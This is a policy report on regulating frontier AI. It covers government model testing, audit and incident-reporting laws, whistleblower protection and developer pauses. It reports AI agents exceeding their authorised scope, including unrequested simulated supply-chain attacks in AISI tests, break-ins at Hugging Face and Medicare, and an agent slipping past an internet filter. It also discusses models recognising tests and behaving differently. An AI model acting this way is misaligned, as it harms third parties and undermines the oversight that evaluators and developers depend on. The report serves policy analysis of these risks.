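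The government would also have to find these people. If CAISI spent all of its $10 million a year on specialists, it might be able to pay for a few dozen. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators, which costs the government less, but a company can later withdraw that access.

### What AISI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September the UK's AISI reported on its test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and the whole test took place in simulation.

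AISI looked at what Astra did beyond its instructions. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, compromising software that other systems depend on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

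Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, and this comparison is probably more informative than either figure alone. Neither figure shows how often the public version of Astra would behave this way, because that version has its classifiers on. But OpenAI's agents attacked a real target, Hugging Face, in July, which is a reason to take the result seriously.

OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its results. OpenAI may well have seen them earlier, but no British law required it to wait for them or act on them.

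### Why a result is hard to turn into a legal standard

If Parliament wanted to forbid the release of any model that attacks systems outside its task too often, it would have to choose a limit, and it isn't obvious whether that should be 5%, 1% or one run in a million. The law would also have to specify the tasks and whether the safeguards are on, because a different setup could produce a rate very different from 29.2%.

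The choice of scoring method similarly affects how dangerous a model looks. A model that succeeds at a difficult attack in 5% of attempts looks fairly harmless when scored on single attempts. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A company would naturally prefer the single-attempt figure.

METR has run into this problem with its "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR published three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's attempts, and did not consider them robust. A law with a threshold between the lowest and highest values would have covered Sol under one scoring rule and exempted it under another.

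Tests can also become too easy. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, nobody could currently show whether a model exceeded it. Harder tasks take time to write and check, and companies have been releasing new models every few months.

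The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models are probably better at telling the two apart.

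An AI model can learn during training to tell a test from real use, and may then behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to. Volkswagen's engineers produced a similar effect deliberately, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a good result will still be weaker evidence than a bad one. Dangerous behaviour in a test shows that the model is capable of it, while good behaviour may mean that the model is safe, that it noticed the test, or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

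This asymmetry is a reason to use tests mainly as alarms. A law could require a company to stop and investigate after a bad result without treating a good one as proof of safety.

### Who is writing the testing standards

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them using "standardised protocols", but few exist. The Act allows providers to rely on the Code of Practice until European standards bodies publish a formal standard. The Code sets requirements for how to test but does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks.

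In the United States, NIST published voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 on running automated benchmark tests of language models. CAISI has also begun an initiative on standards to help AI agents work together securely. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI write further voluntary standards and federal science agencies set up a shared facility for trying out evaluations, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making the government's standards binding.

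AISI's Inspect software, which is free for anyone to use, lets different testers run the same evaluation in the same way. This makes results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide which results are bad enough to matter.

Of these efforts, only the NSA's classified benchmark is known to include an official threshold for a dangerous capability. Other regulators cannot adopt that threshold because it is secret, so the AI Office may have to develop its own the first time it uses Article 92.

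## Outside auditors

An audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require, whereas a model test measures what the model can do. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run a biological weapons test before every release, and it always runs the test and records the results. If the test is too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can pass the audit with full compliance and still release a dangerous model.

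The public can still learn a lot from audits, because most evidence about compliance now comes from the companies. Outsiders know about Anthropic's late round of tests because Anthropic disclosed it, and a less candid company could have kept quiet. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying on what developers write about themselves.

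| Arrangement | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the outsider judges | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, Illinois (law) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether a large developer followed the law and its own framework | The developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| AB 1405 and SB 813, California (laws) | No | Mainly the controls a company needs to comply with state law | The company receives the report |
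| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | How dangerous the model is | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | Yes | Compliance and, for the biggest developers, whether the framework is adequate | The commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | The model, before release | The government could refuse approval |
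| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | The developer and its models | Evaluators would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department |

### An Illinois audit from start to finish

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of frontier developers, according to Skadden. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and doesn't need state approval for its choice. Under the signed text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

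The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without copies may struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputes it months later.

The auditor then checks whether the developer met its duties on frameworks, public reports, internal-use risk summaries and honest statements. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the developer will have written many of the audit criteria itself. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where it can.

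The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. This could be the most useful part, because a late test may be a one-off mistake, but if product managers can overrule the safety staff, similar mistakes are likely to follow.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but on a plain reading of the law, the developer may redact that version too. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full findings. However, the law exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through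 a lawsuit.

A developer that receives an unfavorable report does not have to withdraw a model or follow the auditor's recommendations. But a developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so the attorney general could base a case on the report. The law does not require an auditor who discovers a serious danger to warn the state.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. They regulate auditors but do not require any company to hire one.

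From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The signed text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires them to describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their procedures, including the standards they apply. The agency doesn't have to examine an auditor's competence before registration, and it must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. It can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

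California's independence rules are much more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor can't assess a system it helped to design. It can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may negotiate a job with the developer while auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this ban. An auditor can now start work for the developer within days of finishing a report, which gives anyone hoping to do so a reason to be lenient.

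AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company, but does not require either to publish it. The auditor must disclose in the report any material gaps in its access or evidence, which makes it harder to present a superficial audit as a thorough one.

SB 813 creates a separate designation, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on its findings, and it must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

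The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a voluntary framework, but companies have little reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the new standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Without that presumption, demand for audits will depend on customers, insurers or other laws.

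Illinois could create demand for firms on California's register, since it requires developers to get audits but has few rules about auditors. But the first Illinois audits are due a year before California has to open the register.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires outsiders to test the model, but not to audit the company. Signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator are exempt only if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is necessary while there are few evaluators, but it is easy to abuse. A developer that offers a low fee, a tight deadline and poor access may find that nobody suitable applies. The AI Office could ask to see the terms of the search.

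Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, so that testing can continue. But the Code mostly leaves companies to check whether they are following their own frameworks, with the AI Office as the outside check. In Illinois, auditors check the company, but no independent evaluator has to test the model.

### Verification in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would require compliance audits and a judgment of whether a developer's framework is good enough. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would need annual audits of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed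 independent verification organisation for continuous assessment.

That organisation would judge whether following the framework properly would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This would catch the developer in the earlier example, whose biological test was too easy. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into the law. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations and have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill hardly sets up the office responsible for this work.

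Supporters of the earlier June draft made a similar distinction. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared the draft's verification scheme to an "independent crash test". CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, would have decided how much risk was acceptable. Verifiers would have had the more technical job of checking whether a model met that limit, and would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year.

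Under the MONITOR Act, the work of independent verification organisations would inform a decision on whether the developer may release the model. A bad report could delay a product worth billions, whereas under Illinois's law it may embarrass a company or lead to a penalty. Developers would therefore have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier under the MONITOR Act than under Illinois's law.

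Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. This duty would fill the gap in Illinois's law about warning the state. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and an outside evaluator's report would probably be among its best evidence. A developer might respond by telling its evaluators as little as possible, so evaluators would also need strong rights of access.

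Outside audits have unusually broad support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Developers may support it partly because they would rather be reviewed by a private firm they hire than by a government inspector. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, thinks outside audits alone are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models.

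### The evaluators that companies promised to admit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who works inside a company could notice a skipped test before a release, while an annual audit might not uncover it until months later.

It isn't clear how much progress either company has made since then. The value of the pledges will depend on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's consent. A company that can end the arrangement whenever it likes has some power over all three, even if it never uses that power.

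METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report is the closest thing to a precedent. METR publicly disagreed with some of what Anthropic had written, so reviewers invited by a developer don't necessarily agree with it. But METR reviewed only one section of a document, which is a much smaller job than watching a company develop its models.

The companies in the White House Accord are also due to hire auditors by the end of December. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That may be right if the companies keep to the accord, but no US law requires an audit of a frontier developer before 2028.

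### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron brought in less than 1% of the firm's revenue but mattered far more to the partners who handled the account.

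After Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but in 2002 it created a board to inspect audit firms, banned those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. Illinois's law has no equivalent inspector, and its ban on a "financial interest" doesn't clearly cover an auditor that also sells the developer advice. California does bar business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

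Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit could be a worse problem in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that earns equal fees from four frontier developers loses a quarter of that income if one of them leaves. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve this, because a nonprofit evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

A stronger remedy is to stop the developer from choosing the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories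 polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for frontier models because AI risk is harder to measure than emissions, but random assignment and central payment would be no harder. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way.

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, prefers competition between licensed verifiers, with the government revoking the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Competition can improve methods, but developers may also use it to find the least demanding verifier. The government would therefore have to recheck verifiers' work routinely, so that it finds bad work quickly rather than after a catastrophe.

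### Whether there are enough auditors and standards

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to know how to investigate a company and how its models work. Accounting firms have the first skill, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead of some of the bill's rules. But an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can judge a test of a model's cyberattack skills. People who can judge such tests are in demand at AI companies and government institutes.

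The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. By publication, one writer had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives frontier developers' reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Nobody did anything wrong, but a strict ban on recent ties to developers would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

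A shortage of auditors could also cause delays. Amuse on X worries about a system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, which would favour companies rich enough to wait. The July FRONTIER Act tries to address this by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the audit market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year.

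Agreed criteria are even scarcer. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied in effect that business depends on audited accounts and that AI could benefit from similar confidence.

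The comparison with financial auditing slightly supports the Chamber's position. Financial auditors have one set of standards for gathering evidence and another for what correct accounts look like. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover gathering evidence. Frontier safety does not yet have an agreed equivalent of the standards for correct accounts, which would set, for example, how hard a biological weapons test must be.

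For a compliance audit, the developer's framework can fill that gap if it is specific enough. An auditor can check whether a company ran a named test before a release, but can check little against a promise to test "as appropriate". Illinois's audits therefore look feasible by 2028. Judging whether a framework is adequate is more valuable but much harder, and without agreed criteria a verifier would mostly be giving its own opinion. California's criteria for verification organisations might help, but they are not due until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins.

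## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

EU law and some US state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, often within days. The EU's duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. Britain has no equivalent for AI developers.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

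- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

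The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois law use the same four definitions. Of the four, only deception is reportable before any harm occurs. If spies copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and its threshold is lower than California's. A single death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

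| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (law) | The four kinds of incident above | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, effective January 2027) | Same as California | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
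| SB 315, Illinois (law, effective January 2027) | Same as California | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act (law) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not specified |
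| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Same as the Act | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting duties cover frontier developers of any size, but only large ones can be penalised for not reporting.

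For general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires only that incidents be reported without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the specific deadlines. Meta, which didn't sign the Code, therefore must report incidents but has no fixed deadline. Law firms disagree about where the EU's time limits come from. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, which are the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

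### Suspicion and discovery

New York's 72-hour rule could be faster than California's 15-day rule by more than the deadlines suggest. A developer that finds odd entries in its logs may need weeks to establish what a model did. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's SB 53 refers to "discovering" an incident and doesn't specify whether a strong suspicion is enough, so a developer there could argue that the 15 days begin only when its investigation ends. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the EU Code also covers suspicion, requiring a provider to report when it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

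Early reports are less reliable, and all three state laws let developers amend them. The Code requires updates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an initial report, an update every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories must report the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Those details may be enough to alert an official but not to explain how to prevent a repeat.

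A company may also delay because it fears that a report will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has tried to address this by making clear that reporting an incident under the AI Act is not such an admission, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

The public will see little of what is reported. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws and instead publish anonymised summaries once a year. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to help others fix similar problems could identify the company involved.

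### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The state laws mostly don't cover near misses. The exception is deception by a model, which is covered only if the developer judges that it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Code covers more near misses in practice, because a cybersecurity breach is reportable even if the intruder does no further damage. An attack that a developer stops at the last moment would probably fall outside both the state laws and the Code.

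Requiring reports only after deaths or $1 billion of damage is a serious weakness, because most of the existing evidence comes from near misses. ITPro mentions break-ins by OpenAI's models and by four versions of Anthropic's Claude, but neither company's models are known to have physically hurt anyone. Under such a rule, officials will learn about a pattern too late to act on it.

In US aviation, by contrast, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An AI scheme could similarly offer leniency in exchange for information. It would need a threshold for reporting, since people constantly get around chatbots' safeguards and a duty to report every case would make the important ones hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues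 say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified them on 20 July. According to ITPro, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production database.

The attack looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have died or suffered an injury, so it doesn't meet that part of California's definition. It also caused nothing like $1 billion of damage, as far as anyone has disclosed. That leaves deception, which raises three questions:

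- Did the agents deceive OpenAI, or did they simply get past its barriers? Hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitoring would count as deception, but exploiting a badly secured test environment might not.
- Was the test designed to elicit this behaviour? It was a test of hacking ability, and a test that invites a model to attack a practice target is not obviously one that invites it to deceive its developer. OpenAI could argue that the two are hard to separate.
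- Did the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk? A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists, so there is a good argument that it did.

If the incident had to be reported and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. If OpenAI established the deception later, the deadline was later too. Under the rule that New York and Illinois will apply next year, the deadline would have been 23 July, or earlier if OpenAI had enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred before it identified the agents.

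The EU Code fits the case better, because an intrusion into another company's production database is very likely a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI has signed the Code. The five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, was 25 July, and an update was due by 22 August if the incident was still unresolved.

OpenAI could still argue that the duty did not apply because the agents were running inside a company test, but a provider that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties from the start of training. The Commission also had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, eight days after the deadline, and it is unsettled whether it could punish a company for a report already overdue by then.

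### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

None of the reporting periods would have started on 18 June, because they all depend on what the developer knows. The table shows the deadlines that would follow if OpenAI learned of the access on the first or last day of August, assuming each definition was met.

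| Rule | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | 16 August | 15 September |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force (72 hours) | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 6 August | 5 September |
| EU Code, as a breach of fundamental rights (15 days) | 16 August | 15 September |

A report on 10 September would have missed both shorter deadlines, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned on or after 26 August. Telling the Australian government would not have satisfied these rules anyway, because the reports have to go to US state officials or to the AI Office in Brussels.

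The incident probably didn't meet the state definitions. Opening confidential files, however sensitive, doesn't physically injure anyone. SB 53 probably didn't require a report unless the agent deceived OpenAI to get to the files.

Under the Code, the seriousness of the breach depends partly on what the files contained. Individual patients' records would make a much stronger case for seriousness than internal administrative documents. A bigger obstacle is that the harm occurred in Australia. The Act's fundamental rights category concerns duties under EU law, which generally wouldn't govern Australian records. The Code's wording on cybersecurity breaches has no explicit geographical limit, but OpenAI could argue that the Act exists to protect people in the EU.

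The case exposes two gaps that a shorter deadline wouldn't fix. One is detection, since OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn what its agent had done. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents but sets no standard for how well they must do it. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a way to report problems.

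The other gap is that none of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered. Officials in California may pass a report to the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Data protection law or a contract might require notice to the affected organisation, depending on the country and on what the model accessed.

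### The British and American proposals

In October, Narayan warned that a major cyberattack on Britain like Australia's healthcare breach was "likely, if not inevitable". He plans to explore incident and near-miss reporting through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If this ever leads to duties for developers, the British scheme will be broader than the American state laws.

In its announcement, the Cabinet Office promises to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests hospitals and utilities more than AI companies. This gives some support to the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that reporting might bind only the "victims". A hospital can report that someone has entered its systems, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was. In the Medicare case, a rule that bound only victims would have produced no report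 until the victim noticed or OpenAI disclosed what had happened. The government's later amendments to the bill might close this gap, depending on the regulations that follow.

The American demand is blunter. In October, the Super Intelligence Force warned developers about late reports and "a failure to take responsibility". Stan reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems.

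This would cover far more than SB 53 does. A jailbreak that harms nobody is not a critical safety incident in California, but the force apparently wants it reported. The demand has no evident basis in statute, since Congress hasn't passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. A developer might still comply to stay on good terms with the government, but it can't look up which incidents it has to report or by when.

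### Whistleblower protection in the American states

All these deadlines depend on the developer admitting that a reportable incident has happened. If it decides that an incident doesn't qualify, usually only its staff can object.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the act doesn't list journalists.

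Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who reports a concern gets a monthly update on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except for any director or officer whom the employee has accused. If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that reporting the concern probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

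The main weakness is SB 53's definition of a covered employee, which may exclude an engineer who trains models and happens to see something alarming. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but it helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal. In the Medicare case, for example, if SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the access, an employee who wanted to alert officials would have to rely for protection on a reasonable but mistaken belief that it did, or argue that the access revealed a catastrophic danger.

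Illinois protects the same group and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients for their reports. Its AI act lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. However, BillTrack50 notes that SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith.

New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The loss is limited because New York's labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This is a wider group of people than SB 53 covers.

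### Protection in the EU and the UK

The EU relies on its 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, whatever their role. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also disclose the breach publicly if nobody acts on the report in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. If a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and were then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for the treatment.

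The directive mainly protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it too is weaker when a practice is dangerous but legal. This is less of a problem than in California because the AI Act's duties are broad, and failing to reduce a systemic risk can be a breach. Distance may be a bigger problem, since most frontier researchers work in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office may struggle to use a European court against an American employer.

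British law protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to be illegal. An agreement not to make a protected disclosure is void. Workers have the strongest protection when they tell their employer or an official body on a government list, and disclosures to anyone else must meet stricter conditions. There is no frontier AI regulator to put on that list. The business committee considers the protection insufficient.

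### What former employees told MPs

According to SCL, the former employees who gave evidence to the committee questioned the industry's safety culture and said that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from speaking up. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. But there is a precedent for what they said about contracts and money at OpenAI, which once used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned this in 2024 after the terms became public.

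The laws protect employees against restrictive contracts better than against financial loss. California bars developers from silencing covered employees by contract, and taking away someone's shares because they went to the attorney general would presumably count as retaliation. But much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that they receive only if they stay for several years. Someone who resigns to speak freely usually loses the shares they haven't yet received, even if the company doesn't retaliate.

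SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to a committee of British MPs, so an employee in California who gave the same evidence would have to rely on another law for protection.

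## Powers to stop a model, fines and liability

In 2026 developers halted or delayed their own models several times, and the US government forced one suspension through export controls. The European Commission can legally make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. The three American state laws rely mainly on fines. Britain has no power to stop a frontier model or to fine its developer for releasing it. Several bills in Congress would let an official or a judge halt a dangerous model, and the regulator proposed by the British business committee could also do so.

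### When companies stopped themselves

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In a second escape on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

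The August pauses are over. OpenAI promised not to resume the training it stopped in September until it was confident in its new safeguards, and it is unclear whether that training has resumed. The technology writer Ben Lorica described the pause in the past tense on 2 November in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), which suggests that some training had restarted, but he gave no date.

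Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. If the six weeks began that day, the delay would last until at least 11 January 2027. But he wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the work, so the six weeks may have begun earlier.

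A developer can stop a model faster than any regulator can because it sees the evidence first and needs nobody's permission. It also decides alone when to start again. These pauses mostly affected training, testing and unreleased models, and pausing those costs a company less than withdrawing a product that customers already pay for.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

A government order forced the longest suspension of a released frontier model in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government, worried about jailbreaks, ordered it to exclude foreign nationals. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International. However, Mythos 5 remained restricted for organisations outside the United States.

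So the government caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they led to all users losing access here only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

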